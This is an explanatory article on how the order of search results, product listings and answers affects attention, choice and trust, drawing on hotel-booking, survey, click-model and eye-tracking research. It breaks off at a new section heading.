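# Position effects in ranked outputs: whether the order of AI answers, search results and recommendations sways people more than their content

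## What a position effect is and why it is hard to measure

Search engines, online shops and many AI tools answer a request with a *ranked output*, a set of items in an order that software has chosen. The items may be web links, hotels, songs, suggested lines of code or candidate replies from a chatbot. A *position effect* is the change in what people look at, choose or trust when the same item moves to another place in the order. Psychologists found such effects in memory experiments and surveys long before search engines existed. Economists and computer scientists now study them on shopping sites and in web search.

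Two travellers search the same booking site for a room in the same city. A hotel appears first in one traveller's results and eighth in the other's, with the same price and photographs. The traveller who sees it at the top books it, and the other never opens its page. The hotel's position may explain the difference, but two travellers are too few to tell, since they may simply want different things. Even with data from a million travellers, we couldn't isolate the effect of position if the site always puts its most popular hotels on top, because those hotels might be booked more often in any position.

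### Attention, choice and trust

Position can affect *attention* (what a person looks at), *choice* (what they click, accept or buy) and *trust* (what they believe to be good or true). People often confuse the three, but someone can look at the top hotel and reject it, click the top link and disbelieve it, or believe the top answer and click nothing. Researchers need a different method for each: eye-tracking cameras for attention, logs for choice, and direct questions about what people believe for trust.

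Choosing from a list can take several steps, and position may affect only some of them. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed 166,036 hotel searches on the travel site Expedia, which had put the hotels in random order in about a third of them. In the random lists, hotels near the top drew more clicks, though they were on average no better than the hotels below. Once a traveller had opened a hotel's page, the chance of a booking was about the same wherever the hotel was listed. Hotels near the top sold more rooms only because more people opened their pages.

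*Position bias* is a narrower term for a position effect on someone's judgement of quality, where the order should make no difference. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) told 142 people in Ontario to expect several local wines, then poured each person two to five samples of the same wine. Of the 32 people who tasted two samples, about 70 per cent named the first as their favourite. Because the samples were identical, quality cannot explain that preference, but the experiment also cannot show how large a real difference in quality the order could outweigh.

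### Why rank and quality move together

A booking site ranks its hotels by a score. According to Ursu, the score draws on past clicks and purchases, price, quality and fit with the individual customer, and the software tunes it to predict what people will click or buy. The top hotel is there largely because travellers like it, so it would get more clicks than the others even if position had no effect. Economists call such a ranking endogenous.

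In an invented example, a site shows 1,000 travellers two hotels, always with the Harbour above the Station. The Harbour gets 120 clicks and the Station 60. Travellers may prefer the Harbour, they may favour whichever hotel is on top, or both. The site can tell these three explanations apart only by swapping the hotels for another 1,000 travellers.

| Explanation | Usual order: Harbour, 1st | Usual order: Station, 2nd | Swapped order: Station, 1st | Swapped order: Harbour, 2nd |
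|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the place matters | 120 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Only the hotel matters | 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Both matter | 120 | 60 | 90 | 80 |

The three rows are identical under the usual order, and data from more travellers would not change that. Swapping the hotels lets us compare each hotel's clicks in both places. If both place and hotel matter, the Harbour falls from 120 clicks to 80 when it moves down, and the Station rises from 60 to 90 when it moves up, so each hotel gets 50% more clicks in the top place than in the lower one. The Harbour also gets a third more clicks than the Station when each is in the top place (120 against 90) or the lower one (80 against 60).

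Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, explain this algebraically. In the models they study, the chance that someone clicks item *d* at place *k* rises with the sum θ(*k*) + γ(*d*), where θ(*k*) is the effect of the place and γ(*d*) is the appeal of the item. If each item only ever appears at one place, adding any number to θ(*k*) and subtracting it from the γ of every item shown there leaves the predicted clicks unchanged. No amount of such data can separate the effect of the place from the appeal of the items. Once an item has appeared at both place 1 and place 2, the same γ applies at both. Any number added to θ(1) must then also be added to θ(2), so the data determine the difference between them.

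An item doesn't have to appear in every position, as long as the positions form a connected network, with one item that has appeared at both 1 and 2, another at both 2 and 3, and so on. Hager and colleagues also prove that very similar items in different positions can approximately substitute for true swaps. A system that never moves its top items may provide neither kind of evidence.

If someone skips the top result and clicks the second, that person presumably prefers the second. A click on the top result doesn't allow a similar comparison, because the user may not have seen the one below. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out that preferences inferred this way can only contradict the order on the screen. Software that learns from them alone therefore tends to reverse the list.

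### Swaps and shuffles

Researchers can separate the effect of position from that of quality by moving items for reasons unrelated to their quality. A full shuffle gives every item the same chance of appearing in each position. Over many lists, the items in position 1 are then no better on average than those in position 8, so any lasting difference in clicks is due to position. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, collected large-scale data by altering a major search engine's rankings and observing how clicks changed.

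Shuffling gives users a worse list, and smaller interventions do less damage. Joachims and colleagues note that swapping two neighbouring results reliably shows which of the pair users prefer. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes another design, which randomly swaps the result at position 1 with the result at position *k* so that researchers can count the clicks the same results get in each position. With a single judge, the procedure becomes a *swap test*, in which researchers show the same items in two orders and check whether the judge chooses the same item or the same position both times.

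Randomizing the order can change the conclusion. In the other two thirds of the Expedia searches, travellers saw the site's own order, and hotels near the top had both more clicks and more bookings per click. The second advantage disappeared in the random lists. Without those lists, a researcher would have concluded that a high place helps to persuade people who have already opened a hotel's page. Ursu takes the contrast as evidence that ordinary data overstate the position effect, but not as a measure of how much. The data set contained only searches with at least one click and overrepresented those that ended in a purchase, so the size of the gap means little.

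Swapping items incompletely can leave part of a position effect unmeasured. Reversing a list, for example, keeps the items at its ends at the ends. In *Nudge to nobesity II*, Dayan and Bar-Hillel (2011) gave 240 students one of four versions of a pizzeria menu. Across the versions, they swapped dishes between the ends and the middle of each category and also reversed the order of each category. Dishes did better near the ends. Of the orders for dishes that had moved between the ends and the middle, 56 per cent were made when the dish was near an end, compared with the 50 per cent expected if position had no effect. Dishes did equally well in the top and bottom halves of the lists.

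Dayan and Bar-Hillel then repeated the swap between the ends and middle of the menu with real customers in a Tel Aviv café, where items at the ends got 55 per cent of the orders. This time, items in the top half also got more orders, at 59 per cent. But the café had no upside-down menu, so the same items stayed in the top half throughout. Those items may simply have been more popular, so Dayan and Bar-Hillel did not attribute the difference to position.

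### Order in memory, impressions and surveys

The oldest findings on position effects come from research on memory. When people hear or read a list of words and then try to recall it, they remember the first and last words better than those in between. A graph of recall against position in the list is therefore roughly U-shaped, and is called the *serial-position curve*. Better recall of the first items is the *primacy effect*, and better recall of the last items is the *recency effect*. Researchers now also use both terms to describe how order affects choices and judgements.

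Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, found primacy in judgements of people. He read six traits to a group of 34: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. A second group of 24 heard the same words in reverse. Most of the first group described an able person with some faults, while most of the second described a problem case whose difficulties held back his abilities. Another 24 people then heard both orders, and 14 of them said their impression changed.

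Asch argued that listeners interpret later words to fit the impression set by the first ones, so that "impulsive" suggests energy after "intelligent" and weakness after "envious". He did not think order alone explained the effect. The effect may be modest. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an online record of attempts to repeat Asch's work, lists a later study that found a small primacy effect.

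The order of the possible answers in a survey can shift the result substantially. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) used the 1984 General Social Survey, a national interview survey in the United States. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities of a child and asked for the three most desirable. Good manners made the top three for 26.4 per cent of the people who saw it first on the card and 10.1 per cent of those who saw it last. Honesty dropped from 65.7 to 48.4 per cent when it moved from third place to third from the end, but it was the most popular answer under both orders.

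The survey did not assign the two cards entirely at random, but Krosnick and Alwin judged that this probably made the effect look smaller. They explain the effect partly by *satisficing*, or settling for an acceptable answer to save the effort of finding the best one. Consistent with this explanation, people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies showed larger shifts.

Krosnick and Alwin expected people to favour the last option when options are read aloud. Listeners have little time to think about the first option before they hear the second, and they have the most time to think about the last because interviewers usually pause after it. This reasoning led to the common rule that people favour the first options on a page and the last options read aloud. However, the 1984 experiment tested only options printed on a card, so the part of the rule about spoken options was a prediction.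 Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992) wrote in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* that many findings in the field seemed inconsistent, and that nobody had properly specified when either effect should appear.

Findings about recall do not transfer directly to ranked outputs. People recalling a list can no longer see it, and they remember the middle items less well because those have faded from memory. Memory matters little when people choose from a menu or a page of results, because they can look again at any time.

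The position people favour depends on what they are choosing from. Studies of identical goods, such as cans of soup on a shelf, found that people favour the middle. In *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?*, Bar-Hillel (2019) recounts that she expected the same of menus until her experiments with Dayan showed an advantage at both ends. She explains that people see a whole menu at once but read it one line at a time, whereas identical cans need no reading and the middle one is the easiest to see and reach. On ballots, the first place is the most advantageous, as Bar-Hillel (2015) reports in *Position Effects in Choice from Simultaneous Displays*.

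### When following the order makes sense

A position effect can occur without anyone making a mistake. A traveller who knows that a site sorts hotels by what earlier guests liked has good reason to start at the top and to stop before reading all thirty entries. The effort or attention needed to inspect an item is called its *search cost*, and it may rise further down a list. People who believe the best items come first and people who are reluctant to scroll produce the same pattern of clicks.

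Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024) designed an experiment to separate the effect of search cost from that of the belief that higher-ranked products are better. In *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, participants looked for a product with one visible attribute and another that they could see only after a costly search. One group knew the products were in random order, so any preference for the top had to come from search cost. A second group saw a random order with no explanation, and a third saw lists that tended to put the products with the better hidden attribute first. Both causes contributed to the position effect, and belief was a major part of it.

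This makes results from shuffled lists harder to interpret. In a second experiment, Fong and colleagues began with an informative order and then switched to a random one without telling participants. Participants kept favouring the top for several rounds because they still believed the order was informative, as it had been before the switch. Secretly shuffling a list therefore separates position from quality, but it does not remove the expectations people have already learned about position.

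How much harm a bad ranking can do depends on what causes the position effect. Fong and colleagues estimated what consumers would lose if a platform moved the products worth least to them into the top two places. The estimated loss was 3.3 per cent of consumer surplus, the value that buyers gain beyond what they pay, in a model that did not include people's beliefs about the ranking. It was 0.84 per cent in a model where people gradually learn that the top places have become unreliable and adjust their search.

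## Models that separate attention from trust

Click counts don't show whether people passed over an item because they disliked it or because they never saw it. Computer scientists who work on search engines therefore model clicks with a formula that has one term for seeing an item and another for liking it, and use it to infer from clicks what people wanted. Economists describe the same behaviour as a series of decisions about whether inspecting the next item is worth the effort.

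### The examination model

*Examination* is the event that a person looks at an item at all, whether or not they like it or choose it. The examination model, which many researchers call the position-based model, treats a click as examination followed by approval. For item *d* at position *k*,

P(click) = θ(*k*) × γ(*d*)

where θ(*k*) is the chance that a person examines position *k*, and γ(*d*) is the chance that the item appeals to someone who has examined it. The formula from Hager and colleagues in the previous section added an effect of the place to an effect of the item. This one multiplies two probabilities.

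In an invented example, a booking site shows 1,000 travellers a list with the Mill in first place and the Garden in fourth. All of them look at the Mill, but only 250 look at the Garden. Of those who look, 30 per cent like the Mill and 60 per cent like the Garden, and travellers click on a hotel if they like it. The Mill gets 300 clicks and the Garden gets 150, even though the Garden is twice as appealing to those who see it.

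If the site knows the examination probabilities, it can correct the distortion by dividing each hotel's clicks by the probability for its position. The Mill's 300 clicks divided by 1 are 300, and the Garden's 150 divided by 0.25 are 600. The Garden would therefore have received more clicks than the Mill if everyone had looked at both hotels. This method is called *inverse propensity weighting*, where the propensity is the chance of examination. In practice, the software weights each click by 1/θ(*k*), so a click in fourth place counts as four. It represents the traveller who clicked and three others with the same taste who never looked that far.

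Joachims and colleagues proved that clicks weighted in this way give a correct estimate, on average, of how well any new order would serve the same users. The proof requires every relevant item to have some chance of being examined. The estimate uses only the clicked items, so it doesn't require guessing whether a traveller rejected an unclicked hotel or didn't see it.

A site can estimate θ by swapping items between positions. If the Mill gets 300 clicks per 1,000 travellers in first place and 75 in fourth, then θ(4) is a quarter of θ(1), because the Mill's appeal cancels out of the ratio. Ratios are enough, since multiplying every θ by the same number doesn't change which item scores highest. For seven days, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result on a live search engine for scientific articles with one from a random place among the first 21. Further down the list, the estimated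 chance of examination fell to about 12 per cent of its value at the top.

They then trained a new ranking on about 7,200 ordinary clicks collected over 21 days, weighting each click by these estimates. To compare it with the engine's hand-tuned ranking, they mixed results from both into the lists users saw and recorded which ranking's results users clicked. The new ranking did significantly better.

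Large weights make the method sensitive to chance. At a probability of 12 per cent, one stray click counts as more than eight clicks. Joachims and colleagues also simulated clicks on Yahoo search results that people had rated for relevance. When clicks were few, training on unweighted clicks produced a better ranking than training on weighted ones. With more data, the weighted method did almost as well as training on the ratings themselves, while the unweighted method hardly improved, because extra clicks with the same skew repeat the same error. Errors in θ did the most harm when they made a small probability even smaller, which inflates the weights, and little harm when they made it larger.

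### Reading down until satisfied

In the examination model, a traveller is equally likely to look at the fourth hotel whatever the first three are like. But someone who finds a good hotel in second place may have no reason to go on. In the *cascade model*, people start at the top, consider each item in turn, and leave with the first one they find satisfactory. Guo, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*, write the chance of a click at position *i* as the appeal of the item there times the chance that every item above it failed to appeal:

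P(click at *i*) = γ(*i*) × (1 − γ(1)) × (1 − γ(2)) × … × (1 − γ(*i* − 1))

In this model, a low position is a disadvantage only because of the competition above it. Suppose the three hotels above the Garden each appeal to 30 per cent of travellers. About 34 per cent of travellers (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) reach the Garden, and it gets 206 clicks per 1,000. If the three hotels each appeal to 60 per cent, only about 6 per cent of travellers reach the Garden, and it gets 38. A site that divided both counts by a fixed θ(4) of 0.25 would estimate the Garden's appeal at 823 clicks per 1,000 in the first list and about 154 in the second, although the correct figure is 600 in both.

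*Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020) reports that, in simulations, weighting clicks by position produced considerably worse rankings when readers' next step depended on what they had already clicked than when readers followed the examination model.

Craswell and Taylor tested four explanations of position effects against clicks they gathered by altering a search engine's rankings. The cascade model best explained the clicks at early ranks. The data fitted poorly with two simpler explanations, that some people click the top result indiscriminately and that attention fades with rank.

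Guo and colleagues say the cascade model does less well towards the bottom of the page mainly because it allows only one click per search. They extended it by adding a chance, different for each position, that someone returns to the list after a click and reads on. They fitted this version to logs of 8.8 million searches from July 2008. It predicted the last click on a page much better than a model in which people examine every result and position has no effect.

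However, the rival model was nearly as good overall. On a measure of fit where values closer to zero are better, it averaged −1.401, compared with −1.327 for the extended cascade model and −3.534 for a baseline that treated every result as equally likely to be clicked. It was also very good at predicting the first click. A model with no position effect can do this because the past clicks on a page that usually appears at the top already include the extra clicks it got from being there. Predicting clicks accurately is therefore weak evidence that a model has separated position from quality.

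### When people trust a high rank

People sometimes click on items that turn out not to suit them, which the examples so far have ignored. These mistakes are harmless if they are equally common at every position. If travellers click on an unsuitable hotel 10 per cent of the time wherever it appears, the Mill's weighted count rises from 300 to 370 and the Garden's from 600 to 640, so the Garden stays ahead. Joachims and colleagues prove that, given enough data, such constant errors never change which ranking comes out best.

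The errors do change the result if they are more common near the top. *Trust bias* is the extra chance that people choose an item they have examined because they take its high rank as a sign of quality. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, add it to the examination model:

P(click) = θ(*k*) × [ε⁺(*k*) × γ(*d*) + ε⁻(*k*) × (1 − γ(*d*))]

Now γ(*d*) is the chance that the item really suits the person. Someone who examines a suitable item at position *k* clicks it with probability ε⁺(*k*), and someone who examines an unsuitable one clicks it with probability ε⁻(*k*). Setting ε⁺ to 1 and ε⁻ to 0 gives the plain examination model.

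Agarwal and colleagues fitted this formula to millions of searches from one week in May 2018 in Gmail and Google Drive, where people look for their own messages and files. Each search returned five or six results. They estimated that people who examined a relevant result clicked on it about equally often at every position, while people who examined an irrelevant result clicked on it far more often near the top than lower down, especially in Google Drive. The formula also predicted clicks in the following week's searches better than the plain examination model, by 3 to 5 per cent on a standard measure of fit.

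These are findings about choice, from which Agarwal and colleagues infer trust. They did not ask anyone what they believed about the ranking.

Suppose travellers always click on a hotel that suits them once they have seen it. They also click on an unsuitable hotel 60 per cent of the time when it is listed first and 10 per cent of the time when it is listed fourth. These figures are also invented.

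| | The Mill, in 1st place | The Garden, in 4th place |
|---|---|---|
| Share of travellers the hotel suits | 30% | 60% |
| Travellers who look at it | 1,000 | 250 |
| Clicks from travellers it suits | 300 | 150 |
| Clicks from travellers it does not suit | 420 | 10 |
| All clicks | 720 | 160 |
| Clicks divided by the chance of examination | 720 | 640 |

Dividing clicks by the chance of examination now leaves the worse hotel ahead. Choosing different weights doesn't solve the problem, because the right weight for a position depends on how many people the hotel suits. A hotel that suits nobody would get 600 clicks in first place and 25 in fourth, so a click in fourth place should count 24 times as much. A hotel that suits everybody would get 1,000 clicks in first place and 250 in fourth, so a click in fourth place should count only four times as much.

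Agarwal and colleagues' own remedy was to add another weight that reduces the value of clicks where mistakes are common. In the example, this weight gives the Mill a score of 450 and the Garden about 582, which restores the correct order but understates the gap. It can also get the order wrong. With the same error rates, a first-placed hotel that suits 10 per cent of travellers would score 400, while a fourth-placed hotel that suits 30 per cent would score only about 336.

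*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proves that weighting alone cannot, in general, remove trust bias, and proposes subtracting before dividing. The site first subtracts the clicks that a completely unsuitable item would have drawn at that position, θε⁻ per traveller. It then divides the remainder by θ(ε⁺ − ε⁻), the difference in clicks per traveller between a perfectly suitable item and a completely unsuitable one. This gives (720 − 600) / 0.4 = 300 for the Mill and (160 − 25) / 0.225 = 600 for the Garden. The method is called an affine correction because it combines a shift with a rescaling.

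The benefit of these models to a real search engine is less clear. Agarwal and colleagues tested their weights in Gmail on about 100 million searches per version. Compared with weights estimated from random swaps, the trust-based weights raised the share of searches that ended in a click by 0.33 per cent, a small but statistically significant gain. Weights from the plain examination model, fitted to ordinary logs, raised it by 0.26 per cent, which was not significant. The two gains are too close to show that modelling trust explains the improvement.

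The formula also cannot fully separate attention from trust. Since θ multiplies both ε⁺ and ε⁻, doubling θ at some position and halving both error terms leaves the predicted clicks unchanged. For example, a quarter of travellers might look at the fourth hotel and click readily, or half might look and be half as willing to click. Swapping hotels cannot distinguish these cases, because both predict the same clicks for any hotel in that position.

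This ambiguity doesn't matter for sorting a site's hotels, since the affine correction uses the products θε⁺ and θε⁻ rather than θ itself, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know whether a high position works through attention or through trust. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people examine lower results more often than the plain model implies, and they note that this agrees better with an earlier eye-tracking study. That study recorded where people looked, which clicks don't show.

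### Search cost and belief

Economists usually start from a model of search that Martin Weitzman published in 1979, in which people look at an item only if they expect the information to justify the search cost. Fong and colleagues set out a version for ranked products. Each product has a visible merit *a*, such as a price or a photograph, and a hidden merit *b*, and is worth *a* + *b* to the shopper. The shopper knows how *b* varies from product to product, but learns its value for a particular product only by opening that product's page, at a search cost *c*.

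The shopper gives every unopened product a *reservation value*, *z*. This is the value of an alternative already in hand at which opening the page would be just worth its cost. It solves the equation

*c* = expected value of max(*a* + *b* − *z*, 0)

The right-hand side is the average gain from looking, counting only the cases where the new product turns out better than *z*. The shopper opens products from highest to lowest reservation value. They stop when the best product found so far is worth more than the reservation value of every unopened one, and choose that product.

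Suppose a hotel's visible merit is worth 50 points to a traveller, its hidden merit is worth either 0 or 20 with equal chances, and opening its page takes effort worth 2 points. The hotel is worth 70 if its hidden merit is 20, so the equation is 2 = ½ × (70 − *z*), and *z* is 66. The traveller should open the page if the best hotel found so far is worth 60, but not if it is worth 68.

Rank can enter this calculation through the cost or through the belief about hidden merit. When hidden merit follows a bell curve, Fong and colleagues write the reservation value of a product at rank *k* as

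*z* = *a* + μ(*k*) + σ(*k*) × ζ(*c*(*k*)/σ(*k*))

where μ(*k*) is the hidden merit that the shopper expects at that rank, σ(*k*) is its spread, and ζ is a function that falls as the cost rises. Products lower down have lower reservation values if they take more effort to reach, if shoppers expect less of them, or both.

In the hotel example, suppose the hotel moves to a lower place where opening its page costs 4 points instead of 2. Its reservation value drops from 66 to 62. Suppose instead that the cost stays at 2, but the traveller thinks a hotel in the lower place has only a one in four chance of good hidden merit. The equation becomes 2 = ¼ × (70 − *z*), and *z* is again 62. In both cases the traveller opens the same pages in the same order, so the clicks are identical.

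The explanations lead to different predictions if the site starts putting the hotels with better hidden merit in the lower place and travellers have had time to notice.

| What varies with rank | Old ranking: top place | Old ranking: lower place | Reversed ranking: top place | Reversed ranking: lower place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cost | 66 | 62 | 66 | 62 |
| Only the belief | 66 | 62 | 62 | 66 |

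If position affects only the effort of searching, travellers keep opening the top hotel first, although it is now usually the worse one. They learn to start lower down if position affects only their beliefs about the hotels. A site can therefore steer people towards poor products for longer when position effects come from effort, which was only part of the cause in Fong and colleagues' experiment.

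In this model, belief is close to what computer scientists call trust bias, but economists don't treat it as a mistake. If someone clicks on a top-ranked hotel and finds that it doesn't suit them, that is a wrong click under Agarwal and colleagues' formula, but in Weitzman's model it may still have been a sensible choice.

In Weitzman's model, the shopper knows the visible merit of every product before opening any page. *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* (Greminger, 2021) adds the scrolling that people must do to see what is on a long list. At each point, the shopper can either scroll to discover more products or open the page of one they have already discovered. Products in lower positions lose sales because many shoppers stop scrolling before they see them. Weitzman's model is the special case in which shoppers have already discovered every product.

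### What click logs leave uncertain

Swapping items can separate position from quality if the formula for clicks is right. Hager and colleagues examined what happens when it is wrong. They started from a puzzling finding in earlier research that models trained on a site's clicks get worse at ranking as the site's own ranking improves. These models add together a term for position and a term for the item, and companies such as Airbnb and Yandex have used this kind of model in their search systems.

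Hager and colleagues prove that a good ranking does not in itself bias the estimates. If the formula matches how people click, and the log contains enough swaps or enough similar items in different positions, the estimates are correct whatever ranking produced the log. If the formula is wrong, its errors may correlate with the positions where the site tends to put certain items, and fitting then adjusts the estimated position effect to compensate.

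This can happen when information is missing. Suppose a site moves quiet hotels up its list, but the analyst has no data on noise. The hotels near the top get more clicks than their recorded features predict, so the model attributes the extra clicks to position. Unrecorded business rules can have the same effect.

To test the argument, Hager and colleagues simulated a million searches using data from Microsoft's search engine Bing. Models that matched the simulated users recovered the true position effect, and those that described pages by their features recovered it even from lists that never changed. When the researchers withheld 36 of the 136 features that the ranking had used, the estimates were wrong even with fully shuffled lists, and they got worse as the lists became less random.

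Hager and colleagues reduced the added error by giving more weight to items in places where the site rarely put them. This works only if the site sometimes varies its order, because weighting can't make up for placements that never occur. The weighting also didn't remove the error that remained when the order was fully shuffled.

Adding more features to each hotel's description lowers the risk of leaving out something important, but it also makes it harder to find two similar hotels at different positions in the ranking. The model needs such pairs if the site never swaps the hotels' positions.

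The simulations show how the errors arise, but not how large they are on a real site, where nobody knows the true position effect. Collecting more data would not reveal these errors. In Gmail, Agarwal and colleagues had enough random swaps to estimate the examination probabilities with very little statistical uncertainty, but they still concluded that the examination model behind those estimates described users less accurately than their own model.

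### Assumptions about lists, clicks and readers

The examination model requires position to be a single number that affects everyone alike. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues argue in *Cross-Positional Attention for Debiasing Clicks* that this assumption, and the assumption that people read in a fixed sequence, are too simple for real behaviour and transfer poorly to modern interfaces. In a product grid, for instance, items have neighbours to the side as well as above and below. Some newer models include device type and an item's height on the screen along with its rank. Hager and colleagues point out that the log must then contain similar items across all combinations of these conditions, which is much harder to achieve.

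A click also means different things in different models. In the examination model, it means the user judged the result relevant, whereas in Weitzman's model the user has only decided to look more closely and chooses later. In the Gmail and Drive searches, the list disappeared after one click, so users couldn't compare two results by opening both.

Agarwal and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both left out searches without clicks. Guo and colleagues did so because people in those searches were much more likely to have clicked on an advertisement or something else on the page. This also excludes people who read the results, found the answer in the text and left. They may have paid close attention to the top result and believed it, but a model fitted only to searches with clicks can't account for them.

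The cascade model depends most heavily on people reading downwards. In Fong and colleagues' experiment, people returned to a higher place after clicking lower down in 62 per cent of the searches in which they opened more than one product. Weitzman's model allows for this, because a product in any position can have the highest reservation value if it looks good enough. The examination model also allows for it, because it sets only how often people look at each place, not in what order.

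## What eye tracking shows about search pages

Click logs record what people chose, and the models in the previous section estimate what those people looked at. An eye tracker measures this directly. A camera films the reflections of a light in someone's eyes, and software uses them to calculate where on the screen the person is looking. The eyes rest on one spot for about 200 to 300 milliseconds, then jump to another. Each rest is called a *fixation*. People take in almost nothing during the jumps, so researchers usually treat a fixation on a search result as evidence that someone has examined it.

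In early eye-tracking studies of search pages, researchers could tell which result someone was looking at, but rarely which line. Granka, Feusner and Lorigo, in *Eyetracking in Online Search*, a review of this research, calculate that an eye tracker's typical error was 32 to 53 pixels on a common monitor of the time, while a line of text was about 10 pixels high.

### Looks and clicks by rank

In the earliest of these experiments, students gave the first two results on a Google page about the same amount of attention but clicked the first far more often. Granka, Joachims and Gay (2004), in *Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search*, asked Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions with Google. For five questions, the students had to find a particular web page, such as the Greyhound bus route map, and for the other five, a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain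 in New York. They wrote their own queries. Complete recordings from 26 students covered 397 searches, and the students took an average of 7.8 seconds to choose a link.

The time students spent on a result fell sharply after the second and levelled off from about the sixth. Only five or six results fitted on the screen, so students who read the lower ones had already decided to scroll.

People didn't always compare the top two results before choosing, even though the two got equal attention overall. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a fuller analysis of the Cornell recordings with 29 students, lists what the students had looked at before each click. Before clicking the top link, they had looked at the second result 57 per cent of the time, the third 30 per cent, the fourth 17 per cent and the fifth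 9 per cent. The tracker missed some looks, since it registered the top result itself before only 91 per cent of the clicks on it. Even allowing for that, students hadn't looked at the second result before roughly four in ten of their clicks on the top link.

Students made better-informed choices when they clicked further down the page. Before clicking the third link, they had looked at the first result 74 per cent of the time and the second 83 per cent of the time. This supports the assumption, described earlier, that someone who skips a result and clicks a lower one prefers the lower one.

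### When the first two results changed places

Google usually puts the better result first, so the students may simply have recognised it. To test this, Joachims and colleagues recruited 22 more students and randomly gave each one of three versions of Google. One group saw the normal order, another saw the first two results swapped, and the third saw all the results on the page, usually ten, in reverse. Software changed the pages before they reached the student's browser, and none of the students suspected it. The eye tracker produced usable data for only 16 of the 22. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that six of these were in the normal group and five in each of the others.

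In the normal order, students clicked the top link on 42 per cent of pages and the second link on 8 per cent. After the swap, they clicked Google's first-ranked result, now in second place, on 12 per cent of pages and its second-ranked result, now at the top, on 34 per cent.

The swap often made little difference to the quality of the page. Separate judges compared the links' snippets, or short descriptions, to decide which looked more promising for the question. They rated the first two snippets equal on 50 of the 114 swapped pages, and on another 28 they preferred the one the swap had moved to the top. The counts below leave out pages where a student clicked both links or neither.

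| Order shown | Snippet the judges preferred | Pages | Clicked only the top link | Clicked only the second link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Top | 36 | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Normal | Neither | 29 | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped | Top | 28 | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 36 | 10 | 7 |
| Swapped | Neither | 50 | 11 | 3 |

Where the judges had no preference between the two links, 20 of the students' 24 single clicks went to the top one. Quality mattered too. With the two orders combined, the top link got 34 clicks to the other's 2 when it was the better one, and 15 to 9 when it was the worse one. Position seems to have mattered slightly more than the difference in quality between two neighbouring results, though the 24 clicks in the last comparison are too few to be sure.

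Joachims and colleagues suggest that the students trusted Google to have put the better result first. They called this trust bias, and Agarwal and colleagues later used the same name for a term in their click formula. The trust explanation relies on students having looked at both results about equally often. But many students clicked the top link before looking at the second, and the click counts don't separate those clicks from the rest. Some students may have found the first result good enough and stopped reading, as in the cascade model.

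The statistical tests also make the evidence look stronger than it is. They treat each page as a separate observation, although each student made about 22 searches. One or two students who always clicked the top link could account for much of the pattern.

### Pages in reverse order

Reversing the whole page is a harsher test, because Google's tenth result is usually much worse than its first. Students who saw the reversed pages looked further down, clicked the top link less often than the normal group did, and made 0.64 clicks per search instead of 0.80. The top link still got more clicks than any other, Joachims told the student newspaper The Cornell Daily Sun (*Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google*, 2007).

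The average position of a click moved from 2.66 on normal pages to 4.03 on reversed ones. If students had clicked by position alone, the average would have stayed at 2.66. If they had clicked the same results as before, it would have moved to 8.34, because reversing a list of ten puts the second result ninth and the third eighth. The actual shift was about a quarter of the distance from 2.66 to 8.34. This comparison is rough because the students wrote their own queries and didn't all see the same pages.

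*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports that students examined pages more closely when the results were in a worse order, but still had a lower success rate. The quality of the results they clicked fell only modestly. Judges ranked the snippets on each page from best to worst, and the average rank of a clicked snippet slipped from 2.10 on normal pages to 2.45 on reversed ones.

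In a 2016 repeat of the experiment, German students were better at finding the good results. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018), in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, used the same three orders with 25 students and ten new questions, mostly about Hamburg. In the normal order, Google's top result got about 80 per cent of first clicks. It still got about 55 per cent when moved to second place and about 50 per cent when moved to the bottom of the page.

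The students put more effort into the altered pages, looking at a swapped page for an average of 23.4 seconds and a reversed one for 37.6 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds for a normal page. Position was a better predictor of where they looked than relevance was, but relevance was by far the better predictor of what they clicked.

Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that people may have become better at searching over ten years, or that their students, who mostly studied library and information management, had learned about web search on their courses. The two experiments also differed in how much better the best result was. At Cornell, the judges saw no difference between the first two snippets on about 40% of pages. In the German experiment, the researchers chose the queries, and one result attracted four fifths of the first clicks when it was on top. It is easier to find an obviously better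 result at the bottom of a page than to choose between two similar ones.

The way relevance was measured may also have biased the comparison. The German students rated the snippets themselves after finishing each task, which Schultheiß and colleagues say makes their results more valid than using outside judges. But by then the students had opened some of the pages and might have known which one held the answer. They may have rated a snippet highly because they had clicked it and found the page useful, which would strengthen the measured link between relevance and clicks.

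Position still had some influence even on these students. The first five places on the reversed pages held Google's sixth to tenth results, which nobody in the normal group had clicked, yet each place drew up to 10 per cent of first clicks. Google's top-ranked result lost more than a third of its clicks when it moved from the top of the page to the bottom.

### Moving only the right answer

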